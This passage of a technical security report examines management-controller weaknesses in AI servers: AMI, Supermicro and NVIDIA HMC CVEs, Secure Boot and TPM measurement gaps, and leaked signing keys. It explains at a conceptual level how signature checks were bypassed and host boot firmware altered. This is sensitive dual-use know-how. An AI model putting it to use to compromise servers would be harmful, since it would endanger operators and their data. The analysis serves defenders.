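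Other flaws required a login. The firmware encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys alongside them, and one interface let the team fetch both. Another interface could read and write the IPMI program's memory without checking the region or amount the caller requested. This appears to be the flaw in AMI's entry *CVE-2023-34341* (CVE Program, 2023), which lists MegaRAC versions before 12.7 and 13.5 as affected.

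The worst flaw was in the login code. Before checking any password, it copied the caller's input into a fixed-size buffer without checking the input's length. Input that was too long could overwrite memory beyond the buffer, and the program then jumped to an address the sender could control.

This type of bug is old, and modern operating systems have several protections that make it harder to exploit. They block code from running on the stack, where programs keep temporary data, and place a random value next to that data to check whether it has been overwritten. They also load programs at unpredictable addresses, limit where a program may jump, and may confine it to a sandbox. The AMI firmware had none of these protections, and NVIDIA says the bug was therefore not difficult to exploit. Moore found that HPE's iLO 4 also loads programs at fixed addresses and allows code to run from the stack.

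### Changing the boot from the remote console

After taking over the controller, the team first used its remote keyboard and screen to reach the host's boot menu. A user can edit the options that the bootloader passes to the kernel there, and some options make Linux open a command shell instead of asking for a login. The team edited these options and got a shell on the host without any of its passwords. The host's disk was unencrypted, and the team found old firmware update files on it.

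Secure Boot was off on that machine, and without a firmware password to stop it, the team could have turned it off from the console anyway. Even if Secure Boot had stayed on, it might not have stopped the attack, because it checks signatures on programs, and on an ordinary Linux server the options typed at the boot menu are not part of a signed program. A bootloader password blocks such edits, as does a signed kernel image with its options built in.

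The firmware password helps only if the controller can't change it. Moore lists firmware passwords, along with boot order and TPM setup, among the settings that management commands can access on some products.

On Dell's servers, the controller has another way to affect how the host boots. While the host starts, the controller presents it with virtual disks, and the host runs programs from them before any operating system loads. Dell built this for its own maintenance software, but Moore notes that an attacker who compromises the controller gains the same ability. He doesn't say whether Secure Boot checks these programs. If it does, the attacker could supply only programs with an accepted signature.

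Misuse of the console is hard to spot because administrators can use it too. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* warns that security software on the host can't distinguish an intruder's keystrokes from an administrator's. This route requires restarting the server, though, which Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny (2019) call "noisy" in *Riding the lightning*, because somebody is likely to notice that a production machine went down.

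### Changing the settings in the host's flash

The team also disabled Secure Boot without using the menus. It found an interface through which the controller could read and write the host's SPI flash directly, and used it to change stored firmware settings. NVIDIA says it tested and confirmed this.

The direct write bypassed the signature check on Secure Boot's variables because that check covers only requests from software on the host. At the next boot, the firmware reads the settings from the chip and, on a board like this one, cannot tell that they were written another way. A firmware password doesn't help either, because it protects the setup menu, which the direct write doesn't use.

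Two public records describe what appears to be the same flaw, but with the attacker on the host. In CVE Program's *CVE-2022-42275* (2023), NVIDIA reports that an unauthenticated host could make the controller write to the host's flash, bypassing Secure Boot protections. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-42275* (2023), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, identifies the affected hardware as the DGX A100, an AI server with eight GPUs. AMI published its own record, CVE Program's *CVE-2023-34335* (2023), five months later and credited NVIDIA's team. The record rates the severity 7.7 out of 10, and an assessment CISA added in January 2025 lists no known exploitation.

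A host normally restricts which of its own software can write to the boot flash. Here, that software could get around the restriction by having the controller do the writing, because the controller did not require authentication. On a rented server, a customer with full privileges might therefore have been able to leave altered boot firmware for the next customer without logging in to the controller.

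AMI patched the flaws, and NVIDIA fixed its version in controller firmware 00.19.07. An update can remove the exposed interface, but if the board physically connects the controller to the flash memory, an intruder with full control of the controller's operating system can still use that connection by running their own code.

Some boards put another chip on the flash bus, where it can intercept every transaction from the controller. NCC Group's *Leapfrogging PFR Implementations* describes such products, including Intel PFR and Microsoft's Cerberus. On these boards, the outcome of NVIDIA's test would depend on whether the chip lets the controller write to the region that holds the settings. The chip can't block all writes to that region, because somebody has to be able to change the settings.

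### Reading and changing host memory

Both of these routes take effect when the host boots. A controller that can reach host memory over PCIe can instead attack a running system. PCIe devices such as network cards routinely read and write host memory on their own, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Some controllers are also connected as PCIe devices.

The evidence is strongest for HPE. *Subverting your server through its BMC* (Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2018) showed that the iLO 4 controller could reach the host's main memory. Synacktiv, Périgaud's employer, then connected a modified iLO 4 to PCILeech, a tool for attacking memory (*Using your BMC as a DMA device*). The tool took 2 minutes and 38 seconds to find the Linux kernel in the host's memory and insert a module into it. *HPE iLO 5 security* (Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny, 2021) lists the abuse of direct memory access (DMA) to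 compromise the host's operating system among the earlier results on iLO.

Copying memory in bulk was much slower, at about one megabyte per second. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would take about 39 hours to copy even if all of it sat in host memory. Synacktiv expected that a better implant could go faster. But once intruders have their own code in the kernel, they can instead read the weights from disk at normal speed and send them over the host's network card.

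The published evidence on Dell is less settled. Moore lists Dell's iDRAC next to iLO 4 as a controller that can read host memory, and cites a 2019 conference talk. But the article behind the talk, Iooss's *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM* (2019), reports that every promising lead had failed. Iooss had full control of an iDRAC 8 in a PowerEdge R730 server, but found no access to host memory through its virtual USB devices, its graphics link or a PCIe device that Dell had hidden. One lead remained, a small microcontroller on the PCIe link that the iDRAC loads with code at startup. In the slides for the talk two months later, *iDRACKAR* (2019), Iooss concluded that this microcontroller could probably issue memory requests, but did not demonstrate it. Iooss also expected much of the analysis not to apply to the newer iDRAC 9.

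According to Moore, on Supermicro boards and others with ASPEED chips, the intruder has to clear protective settings, enable the controller to start PCIe transfers and then restart the host. The restart removes the main advantage of this route and is likely to erase anything that was in memory.

The host's defence is the IOMMU, which checks each device's memory requests against a table that the operating system maintains. If the table gives the controller no access to a page, the request fails. But the IOMMU protects memory only after firmware or the operating system turns it on, and administrators often choose a faster pass-through mode that gives devices unrestricted access to memory. Moore adds that the controller may also be able to reach memory that a hypervisor has opened to devices for its virtual machines. An intruder with console access might also switch the IOMMU off in the boot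 options and then access host memory through the controller. Confidential computing provides a separate defence by encrypting host memory.

NVIDIA's result is consistent with Moore's view that the step from controller firmware to host is the hardest of his five. The AMI firmware happened to expose a flash interface, and the machine had Secure Boot off and an unencrypted disk. Another board may give the controller no access to memory and only restricted access to flash. An intruder could then do only what the console allows.

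### What the TPM would record

NVIDIA reports no PCR values from its test, so the effect on PCR 7 has to be inferred from how measured boot works. The firmware records in PCR 7 whether Secure Boot is on, the contents of PK, KEK, db and dbx, and which certificates it used to approve boot programs. Turning Secure Boot off therefore changes PCR 7's final value.

An owner can make a disk key depend on that value by sealing it. The TPM encrypts the key and attaches a policy to it, which for a new policy is roughly

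policy = H(zeros || command code || chosen PCRs || H(their values))

At each boot, software requests the key from the TPM. The TPM recomputes the policy from the current registers and releases the key only if the result matches. If the intruder turned Secure Boot off through the flash, PCR 7 differs and the disk stays locked. A remote verifier that checks PCR 7 would also detect the change.

However, PCR 7 covers just one kind of change.

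| What the intruder does | Where it shows | Would a disk key sealed only to PCR 7 stay locked? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns Secure Boot off, by menu or flash | PCR 7 | Yes |
| Adds their own certificate to db through the flash | PCR 7 | Yes |
| Edits kernel options at the boot menu | PCR 8, with GRUB | No |
| Boots a genuine installation disk of the same Linux distribution | PCR 8 and 9, with GRUB | Probably not |
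| Alters the kernel in memory after boot | No PCR | No, the TPM has already released it |
| Replaces the first boot code, on a board that doesn't check it | No PCR, if the new code submits genuine hashes | No |

The third row shows NVIDIA's console attack. On a server with Secure Boot on and a disk key sealed to PCR 7, the same edit at the boot menu could have made the TPM release the key, because the edit changed neither Secure Boot's settings nor the signed programs. The installation disk in the next row works similarly, since the controller can present it as a virtual drive and it passes Secure Boot under the same certificates.

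Sealing a key to PCR 7 alone saves owners work. An ordinary kernel update changes PCR 9 and a firmware update changes PCR 0, so a key sealed to those registers stays locked after each update until somebody reseals it. Neither update normally changes PCR 7. Sealing to PCR 8 and 9 as well blocks the console route, but owners must then reseal the key after updates that change those registers.

If the disk isn't encrypted and no verifier checks the PCRs, the TPM records the change but the record has no effect. NVIDIA's test machine had an unencrypted disk. An intruder can also boot once with Secure Boot off, alter files on the disk, and then restore the old settings, so that PCR 7 returns to its usual value on the next boot. The TPM's signed reports include a count of its resets, so a verifier that tracks the count could detect the extra boot, but it would need the expected number of restarts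 for comparison.

A locked disk can lead staff to expose its recovery passphrase. They usually have one for when the TPM does not release the disk key, and they are likely to type it into the remote console. Eclypsium notes that an intruder with full control of the controller can monitor everything administrators do there. The intruder could then use the passphrase to unlock a copy of the disk without the TPM. Staff who find a disk unexpectedly locked should first find out why PCR 7 changed, without using the controller to do so.

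If the controller can access the TPM's settings, the intruder may also be able to disable or clear the chip. Clearing it destroys the sealed key, which takes the server out of service but doesn't reveal the data.

### Protecting the code that makes the first measurement

The last row of the table shows the most damaging case, because a sealed disk unlocks and a remote verifier approves the machine. Whether a controller with write access to the flash can cause this depends on Intel Boot Guard or AMD Platform Secure Boot.

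With Boot Guard, an Intel processor first loads a small module signed by Intel and checks its signature. The module compares the server maker's key with a hash in fuses, uses that key to validate a list of approved hashes, and checks the first block of boot firmware against the list. The block runs only if it passes. Rewriting the flash doesn't help the intruder, because they can't change the fuses or the processor's check on Intel's module. The server maker can also configure Boot Guard to measure the first block into PCR 0 without blocking it. An altered block would then run, but code outside the intruder's control would already have recorded its measurement.

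AMD uses a small, separate core inside the processor that starts from read-only memory before the main cores do. This core verifies the first boot firmware with a key whose hash the server maker has fused into the processor. The main cores start running that firmware only if it passes.

Both features check the start of the firmware and rely on it to check the rest. The code that records Secure Boot's settings in PCR 7 usually runs in a later phase. If the server maker left out the later checks, an intruder could replace that code and send genuine values to PCR 7 even with Boot Guard active. Earlier code should still record the replacement in PCR 0, so a verifier has to check both registers. Tereshkin and Zabrocki's implant shows that the controller could write to the flash. Their talk summary mentions neither Boot Guard nor AMD's feature, so it is unclear whether such an implant would run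 on a board with these checks.

Signed firmware can also have flaws. The DGX A100's boot firmware before version 1.18 let a privileged user disable the flash protection, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-42285* (2023). An intruder who can write to the flash could reinstall such a version, and Boot Guard would accept its signature unless the server enforced a minimum version.

Resetting the TPM alone is another way around the PCRs, and it doesn't require replacing the first code. A reset returns the PCRs to their starting values. Normally the processor resets at the same time and measures everything again. But if an intruder could reset only the TPM while their own code was running on the host, that code could send the TPM the measurements of a genuine boot, in order, and then request the disk key.

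A controller could reset the TPM only if the board connected the TPM's reset line to something the controller governs. Moore found that an administrator command on one vendor's controllers can drive pins that reset parts of the board, but he doesn't show that any of these pins resets a TPM separately from the processor. A TPM built into the processor has no external reset line. For a separate TPM chip, the board's wiring diagram would show whether the controller can drive the reset line, but server makers rarely publish these diagrams.

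## Supermicro's firmware signature check and its repeated repairs

An intruder who wants to stay on a management controller can try to replace its firmware, most easily through the ordinary update function. The controller is supposed to reject any image that its maker didn't sign, but many Supermicro servers could be made to accept an altered one. Supermicro disclosed five flaws in this check between January 2025 and January 2026, and its first two rounds of repairs could both be bypassed.

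Supermicro credits Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA, who also worked on the attack on AMI's firmware, with finding the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237. Binarly, a company that sells firmware-scanning software, found the other four. It reported CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 in May 2025, and Supermicro published repairs in September. Within a month Binarly had bypassed both repairs and reported CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, which Supermicro fixed in January 2026.

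All five flaws require administrative access, which Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) says can be either an administrator's login on the controller's web page or administrator rights on the host's operating system. An intruder with neither could still try to trick an administrator into installing the altered image. Supermicro rates the four later flaws 7.2 out of 10, below the 10.0 of CVE-2024-54085, which needed no login.

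That requirement is weaker protection than it sounds, since Lava estimated that it could crack a Supermicro factory password in about an hour. With these flaws, an intruder who had only a login, the mildest level of compromise, could replace the firmware, the deepest level. A customer renting a bare-metal server might have done the same from the host if the provider had left the host's channel to the controller open. Binarly advertised its findings as a possible route to other customers' data and models, but its published tests did not go beyond the controller.

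### How altered code passed the signature check

The check has three steps, as Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes it for Binarly. The controller takes the public key from its current firmware and the signature from the uploaded image. It then reads a table in the uploaded image that lists the image's regions, joins the signed regions end to end and hashes them, usually with SHA-512:

hash = H(first signed region || second signed region || ...)

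Finally, it uses the public key to check the signature against this hash. If they match, it installs the image.

The error is in the second step. The table comes with the image, so whoever prepares the image chooses which bytes the controller hashes. An intruder can't change the signed bytes without breaking the signature, but they can copy those bytes to an unused part of the image, point the table there, and put their own code where the controller boots from.

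In a hypothetical example, the firmware image has four blocks, and the controller always boots from block 1. In the genuine image, block 1 holds the code, block 2 holds the table, and the other two are empty. The maker has signed a single hash computed over the code followed by the table.

| | Genuine image | CVE-2024-10237 | CVE-2025-7937 | CVE-2025-12006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Genuine code | Altered code | Altered code, with a false table in leftover space | Altered code |
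| Block 2 | Genuine table | False table | Genuine code | False table |
| Block 3 | Empty | Genuine code | Genuine table | Genuine code |
| Block 4 | Empty | Genuine table | Empty | Genuine table |
| Listed as signed | Block 1, then block 2 | Block 3, then block 4 | One long region, blocks 2 to 3 | Block 3, then block 4 |
| Listed as unsigned | Blocks 3 and 4 | Nothing | Nothing | One byte of block 2 |

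In every column, the controller hashes the genuine code followed by the genuine table. The hash is the same for all four images, so the maker's signature is valid for each, but only the first boots genuine code.

CVE-2024-10237 was the simplest case because the controller did not restrict what the table could contain. The table also had no fixed location, so the controller searched the image for a marker and used the first table it found. An attacker only had to place a false table before the genuine one.

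### Why the first two repairs failed

Supermicro's first repair required each region in the table to start at a position on a fixed list and allowed only certain regions to count as signed. In the invented image, regions could start only at block 1 or block 2, so the controller would reject the false table in the second column.

However, the repair still allowed the table to list one very long region, and the controller still searched for the table. In the attack tracked as CVE-2025-7937, Binarly placed all the genuine signed content back to back, starting at an allowed position, and listed it as a single region under an allowed name. Binarly put this false table in front of the genuine one. Moving the signed content left the bootloader's usual place free for altered code.

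The second repair, in September 2025, required the table to be at a fixed position and to list a region covering that position. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, believes that Supermicro wanted to stop people from supplying their own table elsewhere in the image. But the region didn't have to be signed or contain the whole table. Binarly therefore put its false table in the required position and listed a single unsigned byte there as a region, which satisfied the new rule without adding anything to the hash. The update had also removed the first repair's restrictions, as Matrosov and Pagani (2026) point out in *Broken Trust*, so Binarly could again move the genuine code wherever it liked. The resulting vulnerability is CVE-2025-12006.

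Some boards, including the X13SEM-F that Binarly tested, use a different version of the check. Their table has always had a fixed position, and every region in it counts as signed. The check ran in OP-TEE, a small separate kernel isolated from the controller's ordinary operating system. It still had the original error, tracked as CVE-2025-6198, which let an intruder edit the table and move genuine content elsewhere.

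Here, too, the September repair required some region to cover the table's position. Binarly split the genuine table into two regions, with a single byte at the required position and the rest in unused space. The false table could keep that one byte unchanged, so the hash still matched. This bypass received the identifier CVE-2025-12007.

Neither September repair compared the table the controller used with the table the signature covered. The genuine table was among the signed bytes, but the controller used a different one. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* identifies the missing comparison as the cause of CVE-2025-12006.

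Supermicro's X12STL-F board already didn't have this problem. Binarly found that it keeps the list of signed regions in the checking code, where someone who prepares a firmware image can't edit it.

### The repair of January 2026

The third round of repairs added the comparison. On boards with the older version of the check, the table must now be at its fixed position and contain an entry for itself that gives that position and its full size and marks it as signed. A false table is therefore included in the hash, so the signature check fails. Supermicro also restored the list of allowed positions for other regions, and the controller now checks the size of some of those regions.

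On the X13SEM-F, regions can now start only at the beginning of the image or at the place near its end where the signature is stored. The image can't be larger than 64 megabytes. Ivanov concludes that, within these limits, nobody can alter the bootloader, kernel, file system or table without changing the hash.

He judges that the new checks block the known attacks and any others that rearrange an image's regions. His judgment is fairly credible because Binarly had broken both earlier repairs and he read the updated code. But he examined only two boards, and his conclusion doesn't cover other kinds of flaw in the update code, such as the two places Tereshkin also found where the first version copied data from the image without checking its length. Supermicro repaired those separately in January 2025.

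Supermicro's January 2026 bulletin lists about 120 affected boards and modules, from the X11 generation to X14. Some need an intermediate firmware version before they can take the repair, so owners have to confirm the final version number on each server. Supermicro says it knows of no malicious use of any of the five flaws.

One of Ivanov's two reservations about the repair concerns the X13SEM-F, where Supermicro put the new checks in a library that runs in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of in OP-TEE. He found no clear reason for this. An intruder with root, meaning full privileges on that operating system, could evade the new checks. An administrator's login doesn't normally give root, so the repair should still stop someone who has only that login. An intruder with root may also be able to write to the controller's flash without using the update function. In that case,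 the only remaining protection is whatever the controller verifies when it next starts.

His other reservation is that Supermicro did not change its signing keys, which matters for older firmware versions.

### Why the root of trust did not stop the altered kernel

Supermicro advertises a hardware root of trust for the controller on the X13SEM-F. This should have caught altered firmware at startup even after the update check let it through. To test this on a real board, Binarly changed 512 bytes of the controller's Linux kernel and used CVE-2025-6198 to install the altered image. It then watched the altered kernel start, using the board's debugging pins.

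At startup, the controller verified only its two-stage bootloader. Binarly had left both stages unchanged, so they passed, and the bootloader then started the kernel without checking it. The update check had been the kernel's only protection. After the September repair, Binarly repeated the test using CVE-2025-12007, and the altered kernel ran whether or not the root of trust was switched on.

Other boards check more of their firmware. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) describes the startup of Supermicro's R12SPD-R, where each bootloader stage verifies the next and the second also verifies the kernel and file systems, so an altered kernel should fail at that stage. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, a design document for controllers that run OpenBMC, also requires the chain of trust to extend into the kernel. On the X12STL-F, however, the root of trust appeared to be switched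 off, although the board's ASPEED chip supports it. When Binarly attached a programming device to the flash chip and wrote untrusted firmware, the controller ran it.

A maker can therefore truthfully say that it signs its firmware and that the controller has a root of trust, even though an intruder may still be able to change most of the code. A signature protects only the bytes that are hashed, and the checking code must identify those bytes without relying on anything the sender can edit. A startup check can detect changes written directly to the flash, which an update check misses, but only in the parts it covers. Even a startup check that covers all of the code leaves out the stored configuration, through which Moore planted his file.

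An owner needs to know which code verifies the controller's kernel and file system at every start. Binarly also advises that, before installing an image, administrators compare its hash with the one Supermicro publishes. This keeps an administrator from installing a doctored download, but it doesn't stop an intruder who uploads the image directly. Once altered firmware is running, it could also fake later updates, as iLOBleed did.

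### Older firmware with a valid signature

An intruder can sometimes use genuine firmware instead of a forged image. On the X13SEM-F, Binarly replaced the newest firmware with an older genuine version, and the controller accepted it. In its advisory on CVE-2025-12007, Binarly reports that this still worked after the September repair. The older version contained the original flaw, so an intruder could have undone the repair by installing an image that Supermicro had signed, and then exploited CVE-2025-6198 as before.

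Supermicro lists rollback protection among the features of its X12 and X13 products but notes that some features may not apply to every product. In Binarly's test, the protection did not stop a downgrade of the controller's firmware on this board.

The January 2026 repair blocks rollback, but only as a side effect. The controller rejects older images because they have regions at positions that the new check no longer allows. If Supermicro later finds a flaw in a version that uses the new positions, the check won't stop anyone from reinstalling it. Matrosov and Pagani also warn that downgrades may become possible again.

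Changing the signing key would be more reliable. The update check uses the public key in the controller's current firmware, so Supermicro could include a new public key in one release and sign all later releases with the matching private key. A controller running that release would reject any firmware signed only with the old key. The release that introduces the new key would still have to be signed with the old one so that the controller's existing firmware accepts it.

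Another method is a minimum version number, which the controller stores and only ever raises. The secure boot design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, requires some way to revoke previously signed firmware.

### Supermicro's test key

The five flaws let attackers bypass the signature check even though they could not forge a signature. In *Signed and Dangerous*, Matrosov and Pagani put leaked keys in a separate class of attack, because an attacker who has the private key can pass even a check that contains no errors.

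In 2024, Binarly found a certificate in Supermicro's controller firmware named "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST." Developers are supposed to remove test keys before selling a product. The startup code on the R12SPD-R accepted a signature that matched any of several keys, including the test key. Binarly confirmed this in an emulator for the checks on the second bootloader stage, the kernel and the file systems. It listed 28 affected products, including the X13SEM-F.

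Someone with the private half of this key could sign a controller bootloader or kernel that these startup checks would accept. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* adds that an intruder with administrative privileges could then install the signed code as a malicious update.

Supermicro disagrees. It told Binarly that the controller must verify the whole image with the production key before it uses the test key on any part of it, so the test key alone can't get an image accepted. It also said that the key meets US government standards for strength and that the company restricts access to the private half.

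Binarly agreed that the test key is strong and is not known to have leaked, so the problem can't be exploited at present. But it found no evidence of the whole-image check, which it could confirm only by reading the chip's permanent memory. The test certificate is valid for almost 50 years, compared with 15 for the production certificate, and Supermicro probably doesn't keep the private key in dedicated security hardware. A year later, Ivanov added that CVE-2025-6198 had defeated a check that used the production key, which weakens Supermicro's argument that the production key makes the test key harmless.

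Supermicro can remove the test key from the firmware with an update. Binarly suspects that some boards also have it in one-time-programmable memory, which nobody can rewrite. Supermicro could retire the key there only if the chip allows it to be marked as invalid. In September 2025, the latest firmware for the X13SEM-F still had the problem.

### PKfail

A similar mistake affected the host's Secure Boot, and in this case the private key did leak. AMI supplied firmware to device makers with a sample Platform Key labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK." The makers were supposed to replace it, but some sold machines that still had it. According to Binarly (2025), a data leak in 2023 included the private half of one such key. Matrosov and Pagani say it had been available on GitHub for six months. Binarly disclosed the problem in 2024 under the name PKfail.

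An intruder with the leaked Platform Key and full privileges on the host could use the key to add their own certificate to db, then boot malicious code with Secure Boot still on. They wouldn't need the direct flash access that NVIDIA's team used, because the firmware would accept the change as properly signed. The change would still show in PCR 7.

Adding the leaked key to the deny list (dbx) doesn't help, because the firmware consults dbx when it verifies boot programs but not when it verifies changes to the lists. The maker or the owner has to replace the Platform Key, and should also check KEK and db for certificates that an intruder may already have added. Binarly (2024) found the leaked key in recently released enterprise devices as well as older ones. Owners can tell whether a server is exposed by checking the name on its Platform Key.

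### The Boot Guard keys leaked from MSI

The 2023 leak at the computer maker MSI exposed keys one level deeper in the boot chain, those for Intel Boot Guard. The ransomware group Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes from MSI, including source code and private keys. A thief with a Boot Guard key can sign their own first block of boot firmware, and every machine with the matching hash in its fuses will accept it. The thief still needs a way to write that firmware to the flash, which some management controllers provide.

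The stolen key is very difficult to revoke because, as Binarly explains, nobody can easily change the hash in the fuses. A firmware update can't make the processor reject the key, so affected machines may remain exposed for as long as they are in use. If Boot Guard also measures the first block, a verifier that checks PCR 0 could still reject a server with an altered block, because the altered block has a different hash even when it is signed with the stolen key.

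Supermicro said in May 2023 that the leak did not affect its products, citing how it generates and uses its private keys. But Boot Guard keys from a separate breach in 2022 turned up on devices from Supermicro, Lenovo and Intel.

### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft is replacing its 2011 Secure Boot certificates with ones from 2023 because the old ones are expiring, not because of a theft. Most machines came with the 2011 certificates in KEK and db. These began to expire in June 2026, and the last of them, for the Windows bootloader, expires in October.

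Whoever holds the private key behind the 2011 certificate for third-party software can sign a bootloader that nearly any machine will run, even after the certificate expires. UEFI firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot program, so a server with only the old certificates still starts the software it started before and would also accept anything newly signed with the old key.

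Such a server will, however, refuse a new version of shim that carries only a 2023 signature. It will also refuse dbx updates that Microsoft signs only under the new KEK certificate, so it won't block the bootloaders those updates revoke. The owner can add that certificate by installing an update signed with the Platform Key, which usually belongs to the server's maker, or by changing the keys in the firmware menu. A server's current protection therefore depends on whether its maker issued an update and whether the owner installed it.

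Installing the new certificates changes PCR 7, so owners also have to reseal any disk keys that depend on it and give verifiers new reference values. Staff who expect this change might approve the new value without checking it, and miss a certificate that an intruder added at the same time. They can avoid this by first reading the measurement log, which lists the contents of db.

Revoking the 2011 certificate would block everything Microsoft has signed with it, including genuine software that owners still use, so Microsoft normally revokes individual programs instead. In 2025, when Binarly found a flaw (CVE-2025-3052) in a program signed under this certificate, Microsoft added 14 hashes to dbx. Many other programs remain trusted. Matrosov and Pagani examined 4,000 recent firmware images and found that the average image trusted about 1,500 boot programs. A flaw in any one of those programs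 could be enough to bypass Secure Boot on a machine that trusts it.

They suggest that owners who depend heavily on Secure Boot install their own certificates. This suits a company that runs the same few Linux systems on thousands of AI servers, because it can sign its own bootloaders and remove Microsoft's certificates from db. It should first test that its network cards and GPUs still start without them, since some expansion cards carry boot code that Microsoft signed.

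## The second controller on NVIDIA's multi-GPU boards

The GPUs in a large AI server usually sit on a separate board with its own management controller. NVIDIA sells such boards under the name HGX to server makers like Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, which build the rest of the server around them. NVIDIA also sells its own complete servers under the name DGX. In the Open Compute Project's *Open Compute Specification HGX Baseboard Contribution*, NVIDIA calls HGX systems the most common platform for AI training in the world.

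An intruder who controls the server's BMC therefore still has to get through a second controller to reach the GPUs. In 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws through which a BMC administrator could take over that controller as well. How much this would help the intruder depends mostly on other chips, which check firmware without relying on either controller.

### How the two controllers share the work

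NVIDIA's firmware guide for the DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, divides the machine into two trays (NVIDIA, 2025). The motherboard tray holds the main processors and the BMC. The GPU tray holds the GPUs, the NVSwitch chips that connect them, and the HGX Management Controller (HMC). The HMC is a replaceable card that plugs into the GPU board (Lenovo, *Install the HMC card*). On the GB200 NVL4, a newer board that carries NVIDIA's own processors as well as GPUs, two cables connect the HMC to the host board (Lenovo, *HMC module cable routing*).

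Administrators normally work through the BMC, which can merge the HMC's Redfish data into its own. Raineri and Ramachandran (2025), in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules*, describe this arrangement as common for accelerator boards, many of which have their own controller. The GPU temperature or firmware version that the BMC shows may therefore be whatever the HMC reported.

AMD's eight-GPU Instinct boards follow the Universal Baseboard design, the example Raineri and Ramachandran give, so a server built around one may well have a second controller too. Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* proposes common management interfaces for such boards because different makers' products have so little in common. But boards that accept the same commands can protect their controllers quite differently, so NVIDIA's two flaws are not evidence for or against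 similar flaws in AMD's boards.

On an HGX server, the server maker supplies the BMC's firmware and NVIDIA supplies the HMC's. Even for NVIDIA's own racks, the company's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* lists a separate signed package for each controller. An owner who updates only the BMC leaves the HMC unpatched.

### How new firmware reaches a GPU

On a DGX server, a GPU firmware update goes through these steps:

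1. The administrator downloads a package for the GPU tray from NVIDIA's support portal.
2. They send it to the BMC through Redfish, with a BMC username and password, either over the network or from the host's operating system.
3. The BMC directs the package to the GPU tray. On a DGX H100, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* tells the administrator to name a single target, HGX_0, for the whole tray.
4. The tray's components update in parallel. According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, they include the GPUs' boot firmware (the VBIOS), the NVSwitches, the root-of-trust chips and an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits.
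5. A cold restart activates most of the new firmware. The root-of-trust chips need somebody to cut the mains power.

The HMC appears to coordinate the fourth step. Lenovo's *Compute tray firmware* describes the whole operation as an HMC update that automatically includes the processor and GPU firmware.

The GPU's existing firmware also takes part in the update. On machines with NVIDIA's Grace processors, NVIDIA's *Known Issues* advises waiting to update until the host reaches the UEFI stage of boot, because before then the GPU firmware can't reliably handle the messages that carry the update. This suggests that the HMC sends the new image to the GPU rather than writing it directly to the GPU's flash. In NVIDIA's 2023 test, by contrast, the BMC wrote to the host's flash itself.

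Any BMC administrator can start this procedure, so an intruder with that login can submit GPU firmware without accessing the HMC directly. Protection therefore depends on whatever checks the image after it is submitted.

Near the end of the procedure, NVIDIA has staff cut and restore the power with an option that resets the BMC to its factory settings, including the username "admin" and the password "admin". Until staff set a new password, anyone who can reach the BMC over the network can log in as an administrator.

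### From BMC administrator to HMC administrator

The first flaw, CVE-2024-0114, is in the HMC on eight-GPU boards of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's list of security bulletins dates it to 4 March 2025. According to NVIDIA's entry, reproduced in GCVE (2025), someone with administrative access to the BMC could get the same access to the HMC. They might then run their own code, read or change data, or put the machine out of service. NVIDIA found the flaw itself, in firmware versions 1.3.0 to 1.5.0.

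Version 1.6.0 contains the fix, as heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reported. The article misprinted the CVE number as CVE-2025-0114, so searches and inventory tools won't find this flaw under that number. UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) has the correct number. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* describes a later DGX release that includes version 1.8.1 of the GPU-tray package, so owners who have kept up with releases have the fix.

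Six months later the same problem appeared on newer boards. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025) dates NVIDIA's bulletin on CVE-2025-23337 to 16 September 2025. The flaw affects the HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, and NVIDIA describes it in almost the same words as the first flaw in the entry listed by GCVE (2025). The affected versions are 1.2 for the GB200, 0.8 for the GB300 and 0.6 for the B300. NVIDIA labels the GB300 version a development release, so on some of these products it probably caught the flaw early.

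NVIDIA has published little about the missing check. The company assigns both flaws to a class that NVD's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) calls "Internal Asset Exposed to Unsafe Debug Access Level or State." Products in this class have a debugging interface with several access levels and assign the wrong level to an internal asset, according to Securitricks' *CVE-2025-23337* (2025). Presumably, a function meant for engineers was open to the BMC's administrator, but the entries don't identify the function.

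The later flaw's severity score of 6.7, compared with 8.1 for the Hopper flaw, understates how serious it is. The scoring formula depends partly on whether an exploit lets the attacker affect a component under separate control. NVIDIA decided that the Hopper flaw does and the later one doesn't, although both lead from the BMC to the HMC. Scored the same way as the Hopper flaw on this point, the later flaw would get 8.2.

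No attacker is known to have exploited either flaw. CISA lists no exploitation in its assessment of either, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) shows that the Hopper flaw is not on CISA's list of exploited flaws. NVIDIA doesn't claim in its entries that an HMC administrator can bypass the signature check on GPU firmware or read GPU memory. CISA rates the technical impact of both flaws as "total", but this rating refers to control of the vulnerable component, here the HMC.

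An intruder would first need administrative access to the BMC, which they may get by cracking a factory password. Administrative access to the HMC would then let them run their own code on the GPU tray and falsify its reports at the source. It might also let them keep access after staff reinstall the BMC's firmware.

The GPU board has other small controllers with flaws of their own. In March 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-33242 in a microcontroller for the CX8 network chips on B300 systems. An attacker could change settings that NVIDIA doesn't support, disrupting the system or tampering with data (GCVE, 2026). This flaw also belongs to a class involving debugging modes. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.4, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026).

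### The chips that check the firmware

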